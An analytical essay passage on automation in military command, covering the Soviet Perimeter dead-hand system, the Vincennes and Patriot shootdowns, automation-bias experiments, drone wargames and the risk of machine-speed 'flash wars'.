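If the crew went ahead, they would launch command rockets, which carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. According to Blair, the station would send the order through a buried low-frequency antenna to launch sites as far as 600 miles away. The rockets would fly over the Soviet missile fields for about 30 minutes, broadcasting the order to fire. The missiles below would launch without any action by their own crews, who would have no operator control. A few officers in the bunker would make the last decision.

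On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet long-range missiles, fired 40 minutes apart, in what looked like an ordinary test. Blair explains that the first was a command rocket from the Kapustin Yar test site. It relayed a launch order to an SS-18 missile in a silo in Kazakhstan, and the SS-18 flew to a target area on the Kamchatka peninsula.

### How automatic was it?

Accounts differ over how much the bunker crew could decide. In 1993 Blair wrote that a small team had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was automatic. Thompson and Hoffman describe officers who could refuse. The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn't Have An Automatic "Dead Hand" Trigger* notes that for years experts treated Perimeter as a fully automatic doomsday machine.

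In practice the difference may be small. By the time the decision passed to the crew in the bunker, they would know that bombs had fallen and that contact with Moscow had been lost, and soldiers are trained to follow a checklist. When Thompson asked Yarynich what he would do if he were alone in the bunker, Yarynich answered, "I cannot say if I would push the button."

The evidence also rests on a few people. Yarynich was a main source for both Thompson and Hoffman, and he had helped build the system he was defending. Blair says American officials corroborated key details, which is some protection against a single witness's mistakes.

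Even less is known about the system today. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* (2009) left open whether it was still running. In 2011 General Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, told a Russian newspaper that the system was on duty. He did not say whether the crew's role had changed, and Yarynich was unsure whether the crew still had a button or used some kind of key.

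### Did it give Soviet leaders more time?

Yarynich argued that Perimeter made nuclear war less likely. "We remove unique responsibility from high politicians and the military," he told Thompson. A leader who hears that missiles are on their way, and expects to be dead in a quarter of an hour, is under great pressure to launch on warning. With Perimeter, he could switch on the system and wait. If the alarm was false, the system would detect no explosions and do nothing. If it was real, retaliation would follow even if he was dead.

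This is a good argument. A mistaken launch is irreversible, while switching on Perimeter by mistake might do very little harm. If Petrov had confirmed the five missiles on his screen in 1983, and Perimeter had been ready, the Soviet leadership could have waited for seismic evidence of an attack before retaliating. A leader who gives up the decision to retaliate after a strike, which he would probably not live to make, could therefore be freer in deciding whether to launch on a warning.

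But Perimeter protected only the order to launch. An American attack on the silos could have destroyed many missiles before the command rockets flew, so Soviet generals still had a reason to fire early. Blair reports that the Soviet Union also adopted launch on warning. Perimeter also did not help a leader who wanted to limit the damage by hitting American missiles before they launched.

Perimeter's sensors could detect an explosion, but not who had caused it or whether the attacker planned further strikes. If a few warheads had destroyed Moscow, all the surviving missiles might have been launched, with no government left to negotiate a halt.

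The American arrangements had some of the same faults. Blair called predelegation the American version of the doomsday machine, with "less technical gadgetry" and more people who could order a launch. The United States also had command rockets and sensors that could detect nuclear explosions around the world, but it never joined them into one system because, Thompson writes, it feared an accident. Soviet political control was stronger in one respect, because Soviet leaders kept the authority to themselves until a crisis was serious enough to switch Perimeter on, whereas American predelegation was a standing permission.

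### A deterrent that nobody had heard of

In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet leader installs a doomsday machine before telling anyone, and a rogue American commander sets it off. Kubrick took the idea from Kahn, as Kahn's former colleague Daniel Ellsberg recounts in an extract published by WTTW. The joke is that a deterrent is useless if the enemy does not know about it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation raised the same objection to Perimeter.

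The Soviet government kept the system secret, and Blair described it in the *New York Times* only in 1993. When Thompson told James Woolsey, a former CIA director, in 2009 that the Soviet Union had built a doomsday device, Woolsey replied, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that."

Because Perimeter was secret, it failed as a commitment. An American planner who thought that killing the Soviet leadership would paralyse the missile force had no reason to change his mind. Secrecy may also have made the system more dangerous, since American war plans of the early 1980s gave high priority to Soviet command posts, and a strike on them would have triggered it. Yarynich's argument still holds, because Perimeter could calm Soviet leaders as long as they themselves knew about it and trusted it.

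### Testing automated threats on British politicians

Nobody has used a publicly announced automatic system to make a nuclear threat, so there is no record of how well one would work. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, tried to find out with survey experiments in Britain. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there.

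In one version Putin keeps the decision to launch, and in the other an AI system will launch automatically if Russian early-warning sensors detect the NATO attack. In both versions British and American intelligence confirm that he has given the order. Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would carry out the threat and said whether they would support British participation in the NATO attack.

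The researchers surveyed 800 members of the public in September 2023 and about 1,060 more in February 2024. In the first survey, the automated version stated that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. They left that sentence out of the second survey to make the test harder. In October 2024 they used the second wording with 117 Members of Parliament, each of whom saw both versions in random order.

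| Effect of automating the threat | First public survey | Second public survey | MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No clear difference (about 39% in both) |
| Support for attacking anyway | Lower | Lower, but possibly by chance | About 9 points lower |
| Belief that Russia might launch by mistake | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No clear difference |

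In the first survey, 20 per cent of respondents strongly opposed attacking when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9 per cent when Putin kept control. Overall support for attacking stayed between 42 and 47 per cent. Automation did not significantly increase support for military spending or for keeping British nuclear weapons, though the researchers had expected it to.

The result for MPs is the hardest to explain. They thought the two threats equally likely to end in nuclear use but were more willing to back down from the automated one. If automation had no effect on their willingness to back down, a gap this large would appear by chance in about 2 surveys out of 100. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimate for the computer, since nobody can bargain with it, or may have thought that backing down from it would be easier to justify to voters.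 The survey did not test either explanation. Seeing the two versions together may also have encouraged MPs to give different answers, although the researchers cite studies suggesting that this is not usually a serious problem.

In a later article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), the same researchers call the effects "meaningful but modest". They also note that respondents in the scenario were told the system was switched on, which a real government could hardly prove to an enemy. Showing the program might reveal its weaknesses, and the government would have good reason to bluff, as Khrushchev did. Schwartz and Horowitz reply that an enemy who thinks the system might exist could still be frightened enough to hold back.

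The experiment gives some support to Schelling's reasoning about commitment. It does not measure the harm the threat could do to the country making it, which was why Kahn refused the bargain. It also has an aggressor using commitment to keep what he has seized, whereas Perimeter was meant to retaliate for an attack.

### An American "dead hand"

In August 2019 two American deterrence specialists, Lowther and McGiffin (2019), proposed in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that the United States build a system of its own. They argued that the American command system dated from a time when missiles had to fly from deep inside Soviet territory, which left time to react. They feared that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and AI would leave a president too little time to make a considered decision and send the order. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, summarised their solution as giving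 AI control over the launch button.

The proposal shared Perimeter's nickname but was meant to solve a different problem. Perimeter did not need to be fast, because it acted only after bombs had exploded and contact with the leadership had been lost. A system meant to overcome a shortage of warning time has to act before the warheads land. It would launch on warning without the president's decision, so a false alarm like the one NORAD's officers dismissed in 1979 could start a war.

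In *Whither Skynet?*, O'Brien (2019) replied within a month that an American dead hand "should remain a dead issue". The United States has less need of one than the Soviet Union had, because it can rely on its submarines. A ChinaTalk interview, *Nukes and AI*, includes the argument that Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command but the United States does not.

Lowther and McGiffin have a point about the weakness of the command system, but more command aircraft, better radio links and a clear line of succession would also strengthen it, and would leave the decision with a person. Schwartz and Horowitz add that nobody has real data on nuclear war to train a machine-learning system, and that its errors might be harder to foresee than those of simple rules like Perimeter's. They advise NATO countries not to automate nuclear launch, and recommend that nuclear states make their retaliatory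 forces harder to destroy, so that fewer governments are tempted to automate.

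## Human supervision of automatic air defences

For more than forty years, air defence crews have supervised weapons that can fire without them. Their record is the best available evidence on whether a person who supervises an automatic weapon controls it in practice.

### Why air defence came first

A sea-skimming missile comes over a ship's radar horizon at roughly 25 kilometres. If it flies just below the speed of sound, the crew have about 80 seconds before it hits. At three times the speed of sound, they have about 25 seconds. They must identify it and fire early enough for their own missile to intercept it, and several missiles may arrive at once. Engineers therefore automated more and more of this work.

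John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, has studied the Patriot air defence system since the late 1970s. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes modes of control ranging from manual to autonomous, which differ most in what happens when no one acts.

| Mode | What people do | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Find the target, decide and fire | The weapon does not fire |
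| Semi-automatic (human in the loop) | Approve each engagement | The weapon does not fire |
| Automatic (human on the loop) | Watch, and stop an engagement that looks wrong | The weapon fires |
| Fully autonomous | Nothing, once the system is on | The weapon fires, and nobody can stop it |

If an operator hesitates over a doubtful target, the weapon holds fire, at least for the moment, when the operator is in the loop and must approve each attack, but it fires when the operator is on the loop and can only intervene to stop it.

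### The Vincennes, July 1988

In 1988, during the Iran-Iraq War, American warships were escorting tankers through the Persian Gulf. An Iraqi aircraft had hit an American warship, the USS Stark, the year before and killed 37 sailors. The US government then told its captains that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first.

The cruiser USS Vincennes carried Aegis, a system of radars and computers that could follow many targets at once. Aegis could fire some weapons automatically, but on 3 July the ship's captain, Will Rogers, had to turn a key to launch the long-range missiles. That morning the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners shared with fighters.

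The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructs the next seven minutes from the Vincennes's data tapes. The airliner stayed inside its corridor, climbed steadily and transmitted a civilian identification code. But an operator on the ship briefly picked up a military code that Iranian F-14 fighters used, and announced an F-14. His equipment did not follow the airliner automatically and he had aimed it at the airfield, so the signal may have come from another aircraft on the ground.

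Rogers told the regional naval commander by radio that he would fire at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turned away. The commander agreed, provided that Rogers warned the aircraft first. The ship sent warnings on the distress frequencies and got no answer. At that time such warnings did not make clear which aircraft the ship was addressing.

Rogers held his fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away because it was not using an attack radar. Then a petty officer began reporting, and by the end shouting, that it was descending and picking up speed, although his own screen showed it climbing. The officer advising Rogers on air threats repeated the report without checking the console in front of him. He testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. Rogers was watching the gunboats on a large display that could not show altitude. He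 turned the firing key when the aircraft was about nine miles away. Two missiles hit it at 13,500 feet, killing all 290 people on board.

A Navy medical team suggested that the petty officer's error was "scenario fulfillment", in which people who already expect an attack discard information that does not fit that expectation. The crew knew of intelligence warnings about the holiday weekend, and Iranian F-14s had recently moved to Bandar Abbas.

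The senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the false report mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought it might have been "pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought Rogers would probably have fired anyway, because an unidentified aircraft was coming straight at him from a military airfield during a battle and could have attacked from 13,000 feet as well as from lower down.

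Rogers had waited at 20 miles for better evidence, which supports Crist's view. If Crowe was right, however, no improvement to the screens would have saved the airliner. Ships had standing instructions to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", so the airliner had to prove itself harmless, and its pilot did not know that. Crist promised to correct the instruction. Crowe asked for a clearer display of whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

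### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

A Patriot battery is a group of land-based missile launchers with a radar and a control cabin. During the invasion of Iraq, its job was to stop ballistic missiles. It could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, but it had no general role against aircraft.

In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile heading straight at them. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) sets out what had gone wrong by then:

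- The computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile drew on many types from around the world, not on what Iraq had, and was broad enough to fit a descending jet.
- The Tornado's identification equipment had failed, probably through a loss of power that gave no warning in the cockpit, so it did not answer the battery's encrypted challenge.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted challenge that all coalition aircraft could answer.
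- Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, which left the crew dependent on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery.

The crew had about a minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. They fired, killing both airmen. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. American investigators concluded that the crew had followed their procedures and rules of engagement, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

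Commanders then let batteries stay in automatic mode but required them to keep their launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before anything fired. On 2 April, interference between radars produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. Hawley writes that the director had forgotten, or never knew, that the batteries under him were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. With no ballistic missile to find, the interceptor's seeker locked on to an American F/A-18. The Register (2004) reported that the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was returning to his aircraft carrier and died instantly.

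An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director because he could have aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews in both cases had done what the Army had trained them to do.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, blamed three weaknesses. The encrypted identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the board could not understand why nobody had fixed it. Air defence units shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but in thirty days it engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties.

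Even a very small error rate can kill people. Two mistaken shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, and the rate per sighting was far lower, because up to 62 batteries could each see many of the flights. Yet two of the 11 engagements were of friendly aircraft. As with the warnings that reached NORAD, false targets made up a large share of the engagements because real targets were so rare.

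### Why watching is hard

After the shootdowns, the general in charge of Army air defence training asked how to keep a crew vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that for the most part nobody can. People are bad at watching for long periods while nothing happens, and they have little reason to check a system that has always been right.

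When something goes wrong, a person who has only been watching has to work out what the computer is doing before correcting it. That takes time and a deeper knowledge of the system than working it by hand would. The Army had assumed that supervising the system took less knowledge, and after the 1991 Gulf War it put less experienced crews on Patriot and trained them for less time, largely in set drills.

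Patriot's design made matters worse. Its engineers had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there are no airliners or friendly jets. The automatic mode gave operators few ways to influence an engagement short of stopping it. Hawley had described most of these dangers in a 1992 paper, and twelve years later one of the Army's investigators told him that the paper had predicted everything.

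American rules on such systems call for "positive human control". Hawley complains that nobody clearly defined the term, and that in practice it could mean little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". He writes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated, whatever mode it is set to.

### Automation bias in experiments

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a computer reports or recommends instead of checking other evidence. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). They gave 80 students a simulated flying task, and half of them had a computer that monitored the instruments and was nearly always right. Students with the computer noticed 59 per cent of the events it failed to point out, while those without it noticed 97 per cent of the same events. When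 the computer gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, although reliable gauges in front of them contradicted it.

A newer experiment suggests that a short course does not solve the problem. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each had 20 hours of training in the use of AI, including how to check its answers. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with suggestions from a language model, which they were free to ignore. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six suggestions. In this small sample, those doctors scored about 73 per cent on average, compared with about 85 per cent for the others.

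The study closest to air defence is Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then let them change their answers after advice from a person or an AI. People who knew nothing about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. If soldiers behave the same way, a brief introduction to a new system could leave them more trusting than no introduction. None of these experiments tested a trained crew facing an apparent missile attack, so they show that the bias exists but not how large it is in combat.

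Automation bias fits the Tornado case well, but not the Vincennes case, where the officers believed one another instead of the computer, which was right. Telling crews to trust the machine less might have saved the Tornado, but the passengers on Flight 655 would have been safer if the ship's crew had trusted it more.

### The case for automatic defences

None of the nine Iraqi missiles that Patriot engaged in 2003 did any damage or killed anyone. Despite his criticism, Hawley thinks a high level of automation is clearly necessary against a mass missile attack, because people approving each shot would fall behind. An operator who trusts the system too little is also a danger.

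Suppose that, faced with the nine real missiles and two false targets of 2003, a more sceptical crew would have stopped half the false engagements but hesitated too long over one real missile in ten. With these invented rates, the crew would on average have spared one aircraft and let through 0.9 of a missile. That would be a good exchange if the missile was going to land in the desert, but a terrible one if it was going to land on a crowded camp. Caution is better when there are thousands of friendly flights and few missiles, while speed matters more in a mass attack with no friendly aircraft nearby. Somebody therefore has to choose the mode to suit the conditions, and a commander can do this hours ahead, when there is time to think.

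Many of the measures that would have saved the two aircraft were also outside the control cabin. A narrower definition of an anti-radiation missile, based on Iraq's actual weapons, would have made the Tornado much less likely to match it. The RAF recommended checking the identification equipment after each take-off and adding a cockpit warning for every failure. *Machine Failing* (2024), a scholarly article on military accidents, argues from the Vincennes and Patriot cases that flaws in procurement and software development contribute to such disasters. Hawley complains that the Pentagon tests its systems with operators only when the design is almost finished and expensive to change.

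The Army improved its training after 2003 and now teaches crews that the system can be wrong and how to question its classifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script. Training and design can reduce the errors, but that does not justify counting on the supervisor to catch the ones that remain. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, doubts more generally that a human in the loop offers much protection.

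### Decisions far below the political leadership

No president or prime minister took part in any of these engagements. A captain fired on Flight 655 with an admiral's consent, and the Patriot decisions went no higher than a battalion headquarters. Political leaders had exercised their control earlier, when they sent the forces and approved the rules for using them. Perfect operators would have prevented some of these deaths but would not have given political leaders any more control over the engagements.

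After the second Patriot shootdown, the Air Force forbade Patriot units to fire without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to request authorisation, so the order effectively removed Patriot from the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot had to stop.

The leaders also had to explain what had happened. Crowe first told the public that the airliner had been diving, outside its corridor and flying at more than 500 miles an hour. All three statements were wrong, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported when the inquiry came out. President Reagan accepted the inquiry's findings, and his spokesman blamed the tragedy on the war between Iran and Iraq, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain,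 Crew*. In Britain, a junior defence minister, Ivor Caplin (2004), gave Parliament the findings on the Tornado.

Many Iranians believed that the United States had shot down Flight 655 on purpose. Iran took the case to the International Court of Justice, and in 1996 the Clinton administration agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million.

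## Uncrewed and autonomous weapons in a crisis

Captain Rogers fired at Flight 655 because he thought it was about to attack a ship with several hundred people on board. An uncrewed aircraft has nobody aboard, so the government that sent it can accept its loss and decide afterwards what to do. An autonomous weapon system, which selects and attacks targets without further human action once activated, may act before that government can decide anything. Many uncrewed weapons are not autonomous. Most of the large drones that air forces have flown since the 1990s have a pilot on the ground who steers by radio and decides whether to fire.

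### The Global Hawk, June 2019

On 20 June 2019, an Iranian missile destroyed an American Global Hawk surveillance drone over the Strait of Hormuz. The drone had the wingspan of an airliner and cost about $130 million. Iran said it had entered Iranian airspace, which the United States denied.

American forces prepared to attack three Iranian sites that night, but President Donald Trump called the attack off. He wrote the next morning that he had stopped it ten minutes beforehand, after a general told him that 150 people would die. He called this "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone".

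Accounts of the evening differ. Trump said that he had not given final approval and that no aircraft were in the air, according to DW's *Trump called off Iran strikes over potential death toll* (2019). WABE's *Trump Says Strike On Iran Was 'Cocked And Loaded'* reports that he approved the strike and cancelled it after the first moves were under way. Shear, Cooper and Schmitt's *Trump Stopped Strike on Iran Because It Was 'Not Proportionate'* questions his account of when he learned the likely death toll. In every version he had time to change his mind, but if his own account is right, he did not hear the likely death toll until everything else was ready.

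The United States responded with a cyberattack instead. Iran may also have had a smaller option. WOAI (2019) reported that Iran claimed to have held fire on a nearby American patrol aircraft carrying 35 people.

One case cannot prove that Trump held back because the aircraft was uncrewed. He had long opposed being drawn into a war in the Middle East, as Fortune (2019) pointed out, and might have held back anyway. His restraint also didn't settle the dispute. The United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and began a much larger air campaign against Iran in February 2026.

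### Lin-Greenberg's wargames

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed across its border, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The type of aircraft may explain the different responses, but the second incident also killed a pilot and followed an earlier shootdown. To isolate the aircraft's effect, the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg ran the same imaginary crisis several times, changing only the aircraft (*Wargame of Drones*, 2022).

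He randomly divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams. Each team played a planning cell at an American air operations centre and had half an hour to write a response plan for a senior commander. In the scenario, Dakastan, an American ally, has a territorial dispute with its neighbour Katunia, and a Katunian missile brings down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft in Dakastani airspace. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three read that it was an MC-12, a small propeller plane, and that its crew of four had died.

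| What the teams recommended | Drone lost (4 teams) | Crewed aircraft lost (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Military strikes on Katunia | 0 | 3 |
| Sending forces to recover remains or wreckage | 1, "if easy" | 2 |
| Diplomacy, sanctions, or moving and displaying forces, instead of strikes | 4 | 0 |

The teams that lost a drone joked about it. "Where do you bury the survivors?" one officer asked, and his team agreed that "we are not going to war over a Predator." All four teams still wanted to deter the next attack. One moved its flights away from the border. Another planned to escort future drones with fighters and threatened force if Katunia fired again.

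After the loss of a crew, an Army colonel said, "The gloves are off." Teams that had lost a crew still tried to keep the fighting small. One chose to hit a single missile battery from friendly airspace, and another picked hangars where few people were likely to die.

If the type of aircraft had made no difference, and three of the seven teams were going to recommend strikes anyway, the chance that they would be exactly the three whose scenario included a dead crew is 1 in 35. That is reasonable evidence of an effect, though seven teams are too few to show how large it is, and Lin-Greenberg did not claim statistical proof.

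The games also could not separate the effect of losing a crewed aircraft from the effect of the deaths, because the loss of the crewed aircraft killed four people. Lin-Greenberg separated the two in a survey of 158 American officers, who chose among five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. They favoured stronger responses to the loss of a crewed aircraft than to the loss of an uncrewed one, even when the pilot had been captured or rescued.

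All the players had military backgrounds and none had to win an election. Nobody played Katunia, so no team saw how an enemy would react to its restraint. An elected leader might feel even more pressure than the players did after a crew's death, which would widen the gap. But an elected leader might also fear looking weak after publicly losing an expensive drone, which would narrow it.

### More shootdowns, with less at stake in each

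If a government expects no serious reply to the loss of a drone, its rivals can expect the same and shoot more of them down. Lin-Greenberg found signs of this in another wargame and develops the point in a later book, *The Remote Revolution*. At an event described in a Boston University piece of the same title, he said that leaders who do not have to risk their own people may start confrontations more often, though generally at a lower intensity. Space Daily quotes him as saying that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder".

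Drones give leaders a useful extra option when they want to answer an insult without killing anybody, but they also make the first step toward conflict easier to take. They reduce the risk of war only if the danger in each incident falls by more than the number of incidents rises, the same condition that applied to survivable forces. Lin-Greenberg accepts that repeated losses could bring a stronger response, particularly from a country with few drones.

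### Two automatic forces

In all these examples, people had time to deliberate. Autonomy could take that time away, and militaries have ordinary reasons to remove the pilot. A remote pilot's radio link can be jammed or hijacked, and every action must wait for signals to travel and the pilot to think. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer expect that in a fight between drone swarms, a force that waits for human approval will lose to one that does not. They cite Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who worked on Pentagon policy for autonomous weapons and who thinks better algorithms may matter more in such a fight than better aircraft.

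Suppose two countries with such forces face each other in a crisis. Each side's software must react to signs of an attack within a fraction of a second, before the enemy destroys its weapons. The first sign may be a false alarm caused by sunlight that looks like a rocket flame, an unexpected manoeuvre or a malfunction. The software fires, and the other side's sensors detect a real attack. Fighting has then started without either government deciding to fight, and both may have wanted peace. Scharre calls this a "flash war".

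A hypothetical example shows the difference in pace. Two countries each program their forces to answer any attack within two seconds, one level higher on a ten-level scale that runs from jamming a radar to attacking a fleet. If one country jams a radar, nine responses take them to the top of the scale in at most 18 seconds.

| Who decides each step | Time for five exchanges |
|---|---|
| Software on both sides, 2 seconds a step | 20 seconds |
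| Software on one side; people on the other, who take 2 minutes | About 10 minutes |
| People on both sides, who take 2 minutes | 20 minutes |

Even if aides could connect the two leaders and their interpreters in five minutes, the automatic forces would have finished the sequence long before then. The middle row is more encouraging, because one slow side stretches the sequence to ten minutes and that side can end it by not replying, though it may have lost many of its ships by then.

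Horowitz's *When Speed Kills* (2019) connects the problem to Schelling's premium on haste. A government that fears losing a war at machine speed has a reason to attack first. Altmann and Sauer add that cheap swarms could threaten the antennas and sensors that nuclear forces depend on, which would give nuclear-armed governments a reason to hurry too.

### Why neither side can test it

A country can test its software only against a copy of that software or a guess at the enemy's, because the enemy keeps the real version secret and can change it overnight.

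Altmann and Sauer's best example is an out-of-print biology textbook whose price on Amazon reached $23.7 million in April 2011. The biologist Michael Eisen noticed the price and worked out that one seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, while the other's program set its price at about 1.27 times the first's. Slightly undercutting a rival is sensible, and charging more may be too for a seller with a better reputation. But 0.9983 × 1.27 is about 1.27, so each round raised both prices by about 27 per cent. At that rate a $100 book costs about $23 million after 52 rounds.

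The same arithmetic applies to two armed forces. If side A's software answers every attack with a counterattack 1.5 times as strong, and side B's software answers with one half as strong, multiplying the two ratios gives 0.75, so any clash dies away. If B then updates its software to answer at 0.8 times the strength, the product rises to 1.2 and every clash grows. B's rule still looks restrained, since each counterattack is weaker than the attack it answers, and A's engineers have changed nothing. Whether a clash grows depends on both rules, and neither government knows both.

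### The flash crash of May 2010

Writers on autonomous weapons usually compare this danger to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices fell by about 9 per cent and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour.

According to the regulators' report that September, an investment firm had set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its sales at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell in fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and began reselling them to one another. At one point more than 27,000 changed hands in 14 seconds. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold even faster. Economists still dispute how much of the fall the program caused.

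An automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange then stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover. Some individual shares kept falling for several minutes, a few to one cent. The exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices.

The analogy with stock market flash crashes holds for the feedback between programs but, as Altmann and Sauer acknowledge, not for the remedy. An exchange has authority over everybody who trades on it, so it can suspend trading for five seconds or cancel trades. Nobody can do the same in a naval battle, where a ship that has been sunk cannot be restored. Regulators also learn from small crashes, which happen all the time, whereas rival armed forces have no harmless way to practise.

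In another respect the analogy exaggerates the danger. A share can change hands thousands of times in a minute, but a drone has to fly to its target and a ship carries a limited number of missiles. An exchange of fire across 200 kilometres of sea would take minutes at least. The argument about speed is therefore most convincing for cyberattacks, jamming and weapons that are already close together when the crisis begins.

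### RAND's wargame

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 RAND study by Yuna Wong and colleagues, included a wargame set in a future where China is the strongest power in East Asia and the United States, Japan and South Korea are trying to balance it. All four countries have autonomous weapons. Wong explained in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the question was whether decisions at machine speed would lead to escalation at machine speed.

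The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research body, published a move-by-move account of a wargame. The United States and Japan exercised around disputed islands with their ships' missile defences set to fully autonomous, while China only watched. China then sent one destroyer to blockade a Japanese port, on the instructions of its AI command system. The American side did not understand the purpose of the blockade, and it failed.

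China then used its submarines to sink an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down some of their uncrewed aircraft. The allies considered this unacceptable and sank a Chinese submarine with its crew, the first people to die in the game. China replied with a full-scale missile attack on the allied fleets, which withdrew after suffering casualties. If the game had continued, the American side would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers.

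Wong said that the first deaths made it "a different game". She concluded that the machines had escalated in ways people did not expect and could not manage. According to RAND's summary, the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows beyond what either side's leaders intended.

The published moves fit a slower escalation at least as well as a flash war. China seems to have thought that sinking an empty ship and shooting down empty aircraft carried little risk, and its opponents tolerated this until they lost patience. People then decided to sink a crewed submarine. This looks more like the drawback Lin-Greenberg found in drones than like a flash war.

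RAND calls the study exploratory. The weapons were imaginary, so people had to decide how the software would behave, and other players might have made different choices. The game shows one way a war could escalate, but it does not measure how likely that is.

The allies mostly kept decisions with people and put machines at risk, whereas China left more decisions to machines and had more people at risk. RAND considered the allied arrangement less likely to cause escalation than the Chinese one. But caution put the allies at a disadvantage, because they kept reacting while China chose when to escalate.

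Players also switched their systems to more autonomous settings to show resolve. This is a new form of what Schelling called commitment, and it works only if the other side notices and understands it. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at interpreting such signals, especially signals that an opponent wants to de-escalate.

### Do armed forces want such weapons?

Officers have strong reasons of their own to avoid weapons they cannot stop. Supervised air defences have already shot down friendly aircraft. Altmann and Sauer accept that armed forces have an incentive to keep people involved, because such accidents could happen too fast for anyone to intervene. In 2016 Robert Work, the American deputy defense secretary, said that the United States would not let machines make lethal decisions, except against threats too fast for people to react to, such as cyberattacks.

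Work also said that a competitor might be more willing to delegate, and that the United States would then have to decide how to compete. Nathan Leys, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (2018), describes the same pressure, in which the person who approves or supervises each attack becomes a liability as reaction times shrink. Commanders' wish for control is therefore a good safeguard in peacetime, but they may abandon it after their first loss to a faster enemy. Commanders also control only their own weapons, while the danger lies in how those weapons interact with the enemy's.

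### Limits set in advance

Engineers can restrict a weapon to a certain area, a certain time or certain kinds of target. In the ten-level illustration, if one side's software needs a person's permission to go above level three, the sequence stops after three or four steps, in about eight seconds, whatever the other side has programmed. A government can adopt such a limit without a treaty. According to Breaking Defense (2024), participants in a wargame by two American research centres, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the Hoover Institution, thought the United States should adopt safety rules for its uncrewed craft even if China refused to.

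Horowitz and Scharre (CNAS, 2021) suggested that governments could partly remedy the secrecy by sharing information about military AI and notifying one another about some uses of it, since they all have an interest in avoiding an unintended war.

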